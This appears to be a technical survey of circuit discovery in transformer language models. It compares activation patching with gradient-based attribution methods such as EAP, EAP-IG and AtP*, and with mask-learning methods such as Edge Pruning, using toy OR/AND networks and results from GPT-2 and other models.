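# Do gradient-based circuit discovery objectives identify causal mechanisms in neural networks?

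## What a circuit is, and what it means to say that it implements a task

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to describe the computations inside trained neural networks as algorithms that a person can follow. A network's weights are open to inspection, and every output follows from them by arithmetic, but *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that a description at that level gives people no grasp of the principles behind the behaviour. Researchers therefore look for circuits. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one particular task, such as picking the right name to end a sentence.

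Researchers found the early circuits slowly, by hand. Newer methods automate the search, and the fastest use gradients, the derivatives that also drive a network's training. Some use gradients to score every connection. Others learn a mask, a set of on/off switches, to find which connections can be removed. Each method has a mathematically defined target, but reaching it does not by itself show that the remaining connections are how the network does the task. The answer depends largely on what people mean when they say that a circuit "implements" a task.

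### The network as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, and MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons, which are small feed-forward networks) transform the vector at a single position. Every component reads the stream and adds its output back to it, so a head in layer 9 can directly read what a head in layer 2 wrote.

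This structure gives the computational graph. Its nodes are the heads and MLP blocks, plus the input and the output, and an edge runs from one node to a later one when the later node reads the earlier one's output. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) search a version of this graph that has about 32,000 edges for GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The graph depends partly on the researcher, who can also use single neurons as nodes or give every token position its own copy of each head. These choices change the range of possible circuits.

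A circuit is a subset of this graph, but definitions differ on which subsets qualify. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as the subgraph responsible for a behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker, operational definition, under which a circuit is a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task. A subgraph can meet the second definition without being responsible for the behaviour.

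Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification (IOI), which is now a standard test task. Given "John and Mary went out; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They measured performance by logit difference, which is the correct name's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) minus the repeated name's logit. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

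A simple algorithm solves the task by listing the names, dropping any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed has 26 attention heads, and its main groups correspond to those steps. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) pass this information to later heads, making them attend less to "John". Name Mover Heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

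### Swapping activations between runs

The basic experiment behind such a claim is activation patching. It needs a clean input, on which the behaviour occurs, and a corrupted input that matches it except for a change that alters the correct answer. For the IOI prompt, "John and Mary went out; Mary gave a drink to" will do, since the answer is now "John". The experiment takes three runs of the model:

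1. Run the model on the clean input and store the activations, the values that its components produce.
2. Run it on the corrupted input and store those activations too.
3. Run it again on one of the two inputs, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored value from the other run. Let all later components recompute, and measure how far the output has moved.

The third run can go in either direction. Putting a corrupted value into the clean run ("noising") tests whether the behaviour breaks without that component's clean value. Putting a clean value into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether that value alone restores the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two tests are not symmetric, and that patching only detects components that process the difference between the two prompts. In the IOI pair above,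 both prompts contain the same two names in the same opening order, so a head that only detects the presence of two people would show no effect, however much the model relies on it.

The quantity that the experiment measures has a name from causal mediation analysis, the indirect effect. Let x be the clean input, x′ the corrupted one, m the metric (logit difference, say), and Z(x′) the value that component Z takes on the corrupted input. Then

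IE(Z) = m(x) − m(x; Z ← Z(x′))

The input is x in both terms, and the only intervention is on Z. Geiger and colleagues compare this with the total effect of changing the whole input, m(x) − m(x′). The denoising counterpart is m(x′; Z ← Z(x)) − m(x′). The noising and denoising effects would be equal in a purely linear network, but transformers are not linear, so the two can differ completely.

### Two copies and a gate

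A network with four variables illustrates this. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes copy it, so A = X and B = X, and the output is Y = A OR B, which is 1 if at least one copy is 1. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this network, and Heimersheim and Nanda work through the same gate. The clean input is X = 1 and the corrupted input is X = 0. The last column shows the results with an AND gate instead, which outputs 1 only if both copies are 1.

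| Run | A | B | A OR B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, with A corrupted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A restored | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean, with A and B corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the OR gate, corrupting A in the clean run doesn't change the output, because B is still 1. The indirect effect of A is therefore zero, and by symmetry so is that of B, even though the output depends only on A and B. Restoring A in the corrupted run fully restores the output. With the AND gate, corrupting A alone is enough to lose the clean output, and restoring A alone doesn't recover it. Using only noising will therefore miss both inputs to an OR gate, and using only denoising will miss both inputs to an AND gate.

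The effects through and around a component also may not add up to the total effect. Geiger and colleagues define a direct effect, the part of the total that does not pass through the chosen component, as m(x) − m(x′; Z ← Z(x)). For A in the OR network, this is 1 − 1 = 0. The part through A is also 0, although the total effect of the input is 1. With AND, both parts are 1, so they add up to twice the total. These numbers are all correct, but each measures the effect of a single change, and the output of a gate depends on the combination of its inputs.

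Real models contain both AND and OR structures. A head that needs an earlier head's output to work behaves like one side of an AND. The best-known OR case is in the IOI circuit. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which they named Backup Name Movers, took over the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda treat these as OR gates but note that the compensation is usually partial. They cite a measurement in which it replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so knocking out the original component still had a detectable, though smaller, effect.

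### Testing a whole circuit

Patching components one at a time identifies candidates for a circuit. To test the circuit as a unit, researchers ablate many components together, removing their contributions. Zero ablation sets an activation to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of prompts. Resample ablation, which is the same operation as noising, replaces it with its value on another input. Wang and colleagues used averages over prompts with three unrelated names, to preserve information about grammar while removing information about which name was repeated. The choice of ablation can change the conclusion about a circuit.

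The standard criteria all compare models with different parts ablated. M denotes the full model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference when everything outside C is ablated.

**Faithfulness** is how close F(C) is to F(M). For the IOI circuit, the gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance. Conmy and colleagues instead use the KL divergence between the circuit's outputs and the model's, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

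A circuit is **sufficient** if it reproduces the behaviour on its own, and **necessary** if removing it destroys the behaviour. In single-component patching, "sufficient" has a weaker sense. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head, which copies "Nobel" one position forward, and one later neuron, which combines the two words. Restoring only the neuron's clean value in a corrupted run brings back "Prize", because that value already contains the result of the head's work, but the neuron could not do the task if the head were missing. Showing that a circuit is sufficient requires a stricter test, in which everything outside the circuit is corrupted.

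**Completeness** means that the circuit contains everything the network uses for the task. Wang and colleagues test it by knocking out the same components in the circuit C and the model M. For every subset K of C, F(C without K) should stay close to F(M without K). If the model has a backup component outside the circuit, some knockout will impair the circuit but not the model.

**Minimality** means that the circuit contains no unnecessary components. In a simple version, removing any component reduces faithfulness. Wang and colleagues use a weaker version, in which a component v counts as necessary if there is some set K of other components in the circuit such that removing v makes a large difference once K has been removed, so that |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large.

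The OR network shows how faithfulness, completeness and minimality differ. The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful, because Y still equals X when we ablate B to zero. It is incomplete, because removing A leaves the circuit with no nodes, while the full model still has B. The circuit {A, B} is complete, but it fails the simple version of minimality, because we can remove either node without losing faithfulness. It passes Wang and colleagues' version, because A becomes indispensable once B is removed. A search for the smallest faithful circuit will therefore discard one of the two nodes the network uses.

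The IOI results show the same tension in a real model. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the correct answer, came within 0.1 of the full model, so it was no less faithful than the proposed 26-head circuit. Only the completeness tests counted against it. On the same tests, the 26-head circuit had small gaps when K was chosen at random or was a whole class of heads, but a greedy search for the worst K found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

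### Automating the search

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates this practice. It starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it replaces the value carried by each incoming edge in turn with that edge's value on the corrupted input, then measures how much this increases the KL divergence from the full model. If the increase is below a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently; otherwise, the edge stays. On the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

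ACDC bases every decision on an exact intervention, but its result can still depend on the order in which it tests edges. Suppose it first tests the edge from B to Y in the OR network. Because A still carries a 1, the output does not change, and ACDC removes the edge. It then keeps the edge from A, because removing that one too would change the output. If it had tested the edge from A first, it would have kept the edge from B instead. Conmy and colleagues report one case in their own experiments where the order of testing affected the result. They also found that ACDC tends to miss heads that work against the correct answer, and that its performance is sensitive to the settings and the metric.

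The other drawback is the compute required, since each candidate edge needs its own run of the model. Researchers introduced gradient methods mainly to avoid these separate runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates every edge's indirect effect from a single gradient computation. But even an estimate that matched the noising experiment perfectly would give both A and B in the OR network a score of zero.

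### Effect, sufficiency, mechanism

People who present a circuit may be making any of three claims, and the claims differ in what they would let a researcher predict.

An effect claim is that a component's score matches the change in output that intervening on that component would produce. If the claim is true, a researcher can predict the result of that patch on those prompts, but not the result of patching two components together, as the gates show. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes effects from mechanisms in statistical terms. Once the model and the intervention are fixed, the indirect effect has one correct value. That value does not establish that the mechanism is located in a high-scoring component, because the network may contain several pathways that are each sufficient for the task.

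A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if its components preserve that behaviour when everything else is ablated. A sufficiency claim therefore supports a prediction about that ablation on prompts of the same kind. In Geiger and colleagues' framework, showing that a circuit preserves a behaviour amounts to confirming a model with three variables: the input, the output and a switch for whether the remaining connections are cut. The model has no variables for intermediate steps.

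To call a circuit a mechanism is to claim that the network produces the behaviour through that circuit. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, adopt a definition from the philosophy of science in which a mechanism performs its function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. Causal abstraction, a theory developed by Geiger and colleagues, makes this claim testable. The researcher writes the proposed algorithm as a causal model with named variables, assigns a group of network components to each variable, and specifies how to translate activations into values of that variable. The algorithm is a correct abstraction of the network if intervening on the network, running it and translating the result always gives the same outcome as translating the intervention, applying it to the algorithm and running the algorithm.

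Their worked example is a task with two pairs of shapes, where the output is true if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm has a variable for whether the first pair matches. If it does match in the current input, we can replace the values of the corresponding neurons with their values from an input whose first pair does not match. Changing the variable from true to false flips the algorithm's output, so the swap must also flip the network's output if the network implements the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

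This requires far more than faithfulness. If the circuit {A} were the mechanism in the OR network, setting B to 1 when X = 0 would leave the output at 0, but the network returns 1. So a circuit can reproduce every input-output pair and still be an incorrect account of how the network computes its output.

A claim about a mechanism should also apply to prompts other than those used to find it, and the IOI circuit had a small success of this kind. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, then repeating the other name as well should make errors more common. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. With an extra mention of John instead, as a control, it was 0.4%. A list of indirect effects on the original prompts would not have suggested this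 experiment, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that they do not fully understand what the heads do on them.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call agreement with a proposed algorithm necessary, but say it does not guarantee that the model implements that algorithm. In practice, researchers have to combine evidence from several kinds of experiment. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, the evidence is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples. The circuit {A} in the OR network fails only the ablation test, because ablating A does not change the output.

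## Scoring edges with gradients, and how the scores compare with exact interventions

Exact patching requires one run of the model per candidate, so the number of runs grows quickly with larger models and finer graphs. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, processes one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of each patch, and researchers can check these estimates by running some of the exact experiments.

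### The first-order estimate

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges to create EAP. Consider an edge from node u to node v. It carries u's output, which is z on the clean input and z′ on the corrupted one. A node's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier nodes, so patching this one edge changes v's input by z′ − z. Let g be the gradient of the metric m with respect to v's input, computed on the clean run. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the metric as a straight line with slope g:

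m(x; edge ← z′) ≈ m(x) + (z′ − z) · g

The indirect effect of the edge is m(x) minus the left-hand side, so its estimate is

IE(u → v) ≈ (z − z′) · g

All edges into v share the same g, and one backward pass computes g for every node. Two forward passes give z and z′, so scoring every edge takes only three passes. Syed and colleagues average the absolute scores over many prompt pairs and keep the highest-scoring edges as the circuit.

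The estimate is exact if the metric is linear between z and z′. If the gradient on the clean run is zero, the estimate is zero even when the patch has an effect. This always happens with KL divergence from the full model, the metric that Conmy and colleagues recommend for ACDC, because it equals zero on the unpatched run and cannot be negative. That run is therefore a minimum, and every gradient there is zero.

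Syed and colleagues compared their estimates with exact patching on a small model that completes Python documentation. The match was weak (R² = 0.27), and the exact effects were on average about half as large as the estimates. For the worst outliers, they gradually moved the edge's activation from its clean to its corrupted value. The metric followed a curve, and EAP's linear estimate overshot it. Yet EAP recovered circuits that people had found by hand at least as well as ACDC on most of their tasks, a success that accurate estimates of individual effects cannot explain.

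### Averaging the gradient along a path

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address the zero-gradient problem with EAP-IG. The added letters stand for integrated gradients, an older method for scoring the inputs of a network. EAP-IG runs the model on blends of the two prompts. If e and e′ are the clean and corrupted prompts as vectors (their token embeddings), the k-th of n blends is e′ + (k/n)(e − e′). With g₁, …, gₙ as the gradients on these runs, the score is

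(z − z′) · (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n

With n = 1, the method is EAP. Hanna and colleagues use n = 5, which makes it about five times slower, but its running time still doesn't depend on the number of edges. KL divergence also becomes usable, because its gradient is generally non-zero on the blended inputs.

### Three small networks

Networks simple enough to work out by hand show what the averaging changes. In each one, the clean input sets all components to 1 and the corrupted input sets them to 0.

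Suppose that a single component A determines the output through Y = min(1, 2A). The output rises until A reaches 1/2 and then stays flat, or saturated. At A = 1 the gradient is 0, so EAP gives A a score of 0, although corrupting A lowers the output from 1 to 0. Along the path from 0 to 1, the gradient is 2 for the first half and 0 for the second. Its average is 1, which is the exact effect. (With only five steps, EAP-IG samples gradients of 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, and arrives at 0.8.)

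To take gradients, we replace the OR and AND gates with smooth formulas, Y = A + B − AB for OR and Y = AB for AND. The gradient with respect to A is 1 − B for OR and B for AND. On the clean input B is 1, so EAP scores A at 0 in the OR network and at 1 in the AND network. Both scores equal the exact noising effect because each formula is linear in A when B is fixed. EAP-IG instead moves A and B together from 0 to 1. When both equal α, the gradients are 1 − α for OR and α for AND, and each averages 1/2 over the path.

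| Network | EAP score of A | Exact effect of corrupting A | Exact effect of restoring A | Path average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = min(1, 2A) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR: Y = A + B − AB | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| AND: Y = AB | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

By symmetry, B has the same scores as A in both gates. The path average therefore detects the redundant pair that noising misses, and its two scores add up to the total effect of 1. But it gives the same scores whether either component is enough or both are needed. In these gates, 1/2 is the mean of the noising and denoising effects, and averaging discards the difference between those effects, which would distinguish the two cases.

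The choice of path causes this. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) also integrates along a path on which only one component changes and all others keep their clean values. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, that integral equals the exact effect of the patch. In the OR network it is 0, since B remains at 1. However, each component needs its own runs, so ten steps for each of the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. EAP-IG needs fewer passes because it changes all components at once, which is also why it measures something other than the indirect effect.

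Results on real tasks are consistent with this. Hanna and colleagues computed exact scores for every edge of GPT-2 small on six tasks. On every task, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact scores, and EAP's had a lower correlation. But EAP-IG's average error was not consistently smaller, and EAP's ranking of all edges was closer to the exact ranking. EAP-IG generally ranked edges better only among the top 50 or so.

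Whether a circuit works can depend on those few edges. On subject–verb agreement (continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are"), EAP scored the edge from the input to the first MLP block too low, and its circuits remained completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP-IG included that edge early. Its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks, but this is little evidence that its scores accurately estimate the edges' effects.

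### Repairs for particular failures

A common form of saturation occurs in attention. A head compares a query from one position with keys from the others, and a softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to 1. Once nearly all the weight is on one token, small changes to the query or key barely change the weights, so the gradient is close to zero even if the full patch would shift the head's attention to another token. Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP*, recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key, then multiplies the actual change in attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

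AtP* also addresses cancellation. Suppose a component adds 10 to the metric directly and subtracts 9.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the estimate of the second part is 5% too large, the estimated total is 0.025, a twentieth of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute scores. On Pythia-12B, an open language model, most of the improvement came from the softmax repair. Kramár and colleagues use the scores only as a filter, running exact patching on components in order of estimated effect. They then patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical bound on any large effects they have missed.

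*RelP* (2025) introduced relevance patching, which keeps the difference in activations but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for distributing a network's output over its components. *RelP* presents the method as a more faithful approximation to activation patching that uses a similar amount of compute. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the method leaves the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass it treats some quantities as constants and halves the gradients through the products in gated MLPs. For a product AB, multiplying each factor's activation by its ordinary gradient gives each factor a score of AB, so the scores add up to twice the output. Halving the gradients makes the scores add up to AB. The result is no longer a Taylor estimate of the network's own response, so it has to be justified by comparison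 with exact patching.

*EAP-GP* (2025) also addresses saturation, replacing EAP-IG's straight path with one that adapts to the gradients. The benefit depends on the task. When the task was to name a country's capital and 99.2% of edges were removed, circuit faithfulness was 44% for EAP, 75% for EAP-IG and 83% for EAP-GP. On IOI, the three methods were much closer, and EAP-IG was slightly ahead of EAP-GP at some circuit sizes.

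All these methods still give an edge one score for the whole prompt, which can hide effects that occur only at certain positions. For example, a head might matter only where a name is repeated. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) extends EAP to score each token position separately. Since prompts differ in length, it aligns them using a schema, which marks spans of text that have the same role in every example. Language models write and apply the schemas. The resulting circuits had a better trade-off between size and faithfulness. Scoring positions separately makes the graph more detailed, but each score is still a first-order estimate.

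### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang give a more general account of the error. Let a be a component's activation, δ the change that a patch makes to it, and M the metric as a function of that activation. The true change is M(a + δ) − M(a), and attribution patching estimates it as ∇M · δ. The difference between them is

E = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M. The first term measures how strongly the metric curves in the direction of the patch, and Φ is the remainder. If H changes at a rate of at most L along the path, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6. For small patches, the Hessian term dominates.

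Most of the error in the scores comes from how later layers respond to the patch, rather than from the local curvature of the component itself, such as that of a neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang measured local curvature and the curvature of the whole network across three model families. The two differed by a factor of 2 to 66, and their correlation was only 0.04. Correcting the scores with local curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than those of the uncorrected scores. Inspecting a neuron in isolation therefore does not show whether its score is accurate.

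Their reliability score compares the missing term with the estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M · δ|)

A value near 0 means the second-order term hardly matters, and a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a smaller model from the same family, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate.

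The correction adds ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate. Computing Hδ takes one more backward pass and doesn't require constructing H. On Pythia-410M, this took 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching. A large patch can make the corrected estimate overshoot, so Zhang and Wang also split the patch into K smaller steps. This takes K times as much computation and divides the bound on the remainder by K². The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

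| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well for IOI in two of these models but leaves most of the error for factual recall. More integration steps may not fix the remaining cases. Integrating along one head's path should converge to the exact effect as steps are added, but on Pythia-410M's IOI task the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. This suggests that some of the error doesn't come from the Taylor expansion.

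The one-step correction is also limited in the saturated network from earlier. It adds nothing there because the gradient and second derivative of min(1, 2A) are both 0 at A = 1. Splitting the patch into five steps recovers 0.8 of the effect, the same as EAP-IG. The function's sharp corner violates the smoothness assumption, but a smooth curve that is almost flat at the clean value would cause much the same problem.

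Better estimates change which heads appear in a circuit. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small has the seventh-largest exact effect on IOI, but attribution patching underestimated this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold, and the one-step correction moved it up to 12th. For the top 20 heads, agreement with exact patching rose from 95% to 100%. On the year-completion task, agreement for the top five heads rose from 70% to 83% with five steps. The correlation between the full rankings hardly changed, so the gains came from heads near the cut-off. All these tests use a ranking by exact single-head effects as the reference, so they support claims about effects but don't test claims about mechanisms.

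Zhang and Wang also compared the corrections on attention heads in Pythia-410M. The error was 4.4% without correction, 2.9% with AtP* and 1.0% with their own. But they had to reimplement AtP*, and their description of its gradient-dropping step differs from the layer-by-layer procedure of Kramár and colleagues, so the comparison may not be fair to the original AtP*.

The accuracy of the scores depends at least as much on the type of component as on the method. In Pythia-410M, the median error of plain attribution patching was about 4% for attention heads and for neurons after their activation function, 35% for neurons before it, and 45% for the whole residual stream at a layer. A single accuracy figure for attribution patching is therefore of little use without the type of component.

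### Correcting scores with a few exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) looked for patterns in the errors. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. On a single prompt, errors tended to have the same sign, and each component's error tended to recur across prompts of the same task.

Their method, Guided-AP, uses both patterns. On a single prompt, it exactly patches a small sample of components chosen to cover the full range of estimated effects. It then adjusts the estimates for all unmeasured components by the median error in this sample. The rest of the budget is used to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates, and the measured effects replace those estimates. With 256 exact measurements for the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26%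 lower than when the same computing time was used only to check the largest estimates.

The sampled components have to be representative. When the median error came from the components with the largest estimates instead, the adjustment made the results worse in eight of nine settings. Learning each component's typical error from earlier prompts can fail in a similar way. It reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but increased it by 52% for IOI on Qwen2.5-7B. That experiment also measured mainly components with large estimates, whose errors may not be typical.

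The adjustment may not be necessary for finding the main components. On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP and plain checking both identified nearly all of the ten largest effects. The adjustment makes the many smaller scores more accurate, which matters if a researcher wants to add or compare them. Zhang, Zheng and Wang caution that low error in estimating separate effects does not imply a faithful circuit.

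### Finding circuits without corrupted inputs

Every method so far needs a corrupted prompt, and its scores depend on what the researcher chose to change. Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, published in November 2026, uses paraphrases instead. It differentiates the task's loss with respect to the model's weights, whereas EAP differentiates with respect to activations. The procedure has three steps:

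1. For each of 100 examples of the task, compute the gradient on five paraphrases and average the results, so that effects of the particular wording tend to cancel.
2. In each layer, separately for attention and for the MLP, stack the averaged gradients and apply singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of their size. Keep enough directions to cover 95%.
3. Score each head or MLP matrix by its share of those directions, adjusted for its number of weights. Multiply this by how consistently the gradients in its block point the same way across examples.

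The method still uses a contrast, because the loss typically compares the correct answer with an incorrect one, but it doesn't need matched pairs of prompts.

A gradient with respect to weights measures the effect of a tiny change to the weights. It doesn't directly predict the effect of swapping an activation for its value on another input. The causal evidence therefore comes from a later test, in which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues patch the top-ranked heads using ordinary clean and corrupted prompts. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, SCA's rankings performed about as well as those of EAP and EAP-IG, and within the top ten heads they performed better on four of the tasks. All ten of SCA's top heads for IOI belong to the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues. Ranking heads by the size of the same gradients did little better than chance, so the decomposition extracts useful information.

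This is good evidence that the high-ranked heads affect the output, but weaker evidence about the low-ranked ones. SCA computes gradients only on clean prompts, so if A = wX feeds the saturated path or the OR gate, the gradient with respect to w is 0, just as EAP's is. Paraphrasing doesn't help if the component is saturated on every paraphrase. The patching test is also ambiguous, because the formula for the score restores clean activations in a corrupted run, while the results are described as replacing clean activations with corrupted ones. As the gates show, these two interventions can give opposite results for redundant heads. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call the directions "interpretive lenses rather than guaranteed mediators".

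### What exact effects leave open

Hanna and colleagues also built circuits from each edge's exact indirect effect, which avoids all these problems. On IOI with logit difference as the metric, those circuits quickly exceeded 80% faithfulness, while circuits from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at around 60%. But when the task was to name an object's category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems"), the circuit from EAP-IG with KL divergence was fully faithful at 2,000 edges, and neither circuit from exact scores came close. They warn that it may have achieved this by leaving out heads that work against the correct answer. Either way, selecting edges by their exact separate effects did not produce the most faithful circuit on this task.

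The reason is that a circuit test patches many edges together. To second order, patching components i and j together changes the output by the sum of their separate changes plus a cross term, δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, which depends on both. In the OR network, this term accounts for the entire fall of 1 in the output. In the AND network, the separate changes add up to a fall of 2, and the cross term adds 1 back, giving the correct total fall of 1.

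Computing every cross term is infeasible for most models. GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs, not counting groups of three or more. We also can't assume that the terms are small enough to ignore. Zhang, Zheng and Wang used Qwen3-8B on IOI to compare the curvature from each head's own activation with the combined curvature from its pairings with other heads. The curvature from pairings was larger by a median factor of 5.8 among 32 heads and 77 among all 1,152. Many of these terms may cancel in a joint patch, but we can't tell from the separate scores whether they do.

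Two networks can therefore have the same list of exact effects and work differently. Suppose corrupting A alone lowers the output by 1, and so does corrupting B alone. The network could be an AND gate, where corrupting both also lowers the output by 1, or it could output A + B, where corrupting both lowers it by 2.

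## Learning which edges to keep by gradient descent

A circuit test patches many edges at once, so one alternative to scoring edges separately is to search for a set of edges that passes the test. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) look for the circuit, up to a given size, whose output is closest to the full model's. GPT-2 small has 2^32,491 possible circuits, too many to try one by one, so their method, Edge Pruning, freezes the model's weights, puts a switch on every edge, and trains all the switches together by gradient descent.

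### Making the switches trainable

Let z be the switch on the edge from node u to node v. During training, v receives

z · (u's clean output) + (1 − z) · (u's corrupted output)

The edge is intact at z = 1 and patched, as in noising, at z = 0. Values in between blend the original and patched activations, which gives the output a gradient with respect to z. Because each node receives its own blend of earlier outputs, the program has to store those outputs separately instead of as one running sum, which takes more memory.

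Blending alone isn't enough. Training could end with thousands of switches at 0.3, which doesn't define a subgraph. We also can't train on the number of open switches, because a small change to a switch usually leaves that number the same. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, solved both problems for network compression by making each switch random. Training adjusts a parameter log α for each switch, and every run samples a value for z:

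1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β). The sigmoid σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the temperature β controls how strongly samples cluster near the ends.
2. Stretch s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1.
3. Set negative values to exactly 0 and values above 1 to exactly 1.

This "hard-concrete" switch is often exactly 0 or 1, but it still passes gradients to log α when it falls in between. The probability that it isn't zero is σ(log α − β log(0.1/1.1)), which is smooth. Adding these probabilities over all switches gives the expected number that are at least partly open, which training can penalise.

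In *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) apply DiscoGP to individual weights as well as edges. DiscoGP uses a Gumbel-sigmoid switch. The noise has the same distribution, but the forward pass rounds s to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5. Since rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, the backward pass uses the gradient of s instead, which is called the straight-through estimator. Every run then tests a real subgraph, but the gradient is biased, as Louizos and colleagues had pointed out.

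Hard-concrete switches also have to be rounded to open or closed after training. Bhaskar and colleagues take the average switch value as the share of switches to keep, then search for the threshold, usually between 0.2 and 0.8, that keeps that share. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) put switches on blocks, heads and neurons instead of edges. They keep a switch if log α > β log(0.1/1.1), meaning its probability of being non-zero is above one half. A switch just above this threshold was completely closed in almost half of its samples, but rounding opens it permanently. The final circuit can therefore behave differently from the networks on which the loss was computed, so its faithfulness has to be measured again.

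### Four losses

*IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) replaces removed activations with random noise, so training needs no corrupted prompts. The table compares its loss with the other three. In the table, p is the full model's output distribution, p_C is the circuit's, and p_R is the remainder's, where the remainder is the model with the circuit removed.

| Method | A removed part becomes | Loss |
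|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning | its value on the corrupted input | KL(p, p_C) + λ₁(t − r) + λ₂(t − r)² |
| DiscoGP | zero | −log p_C(ŷ) + λ_c · CE(uniform, p_R) + λ_s · (average probability that a switch is on) |
| Multi-Granular Node Pruning | its value on the corrupted input | (1 − λ)[KL(p, p_C) + max(0, M − d)] + λ · (expected number of non-zero switches) |
| IBCircuit | Gaussian noise | KL(p, p_C) + β · (information that the circuit retains) |

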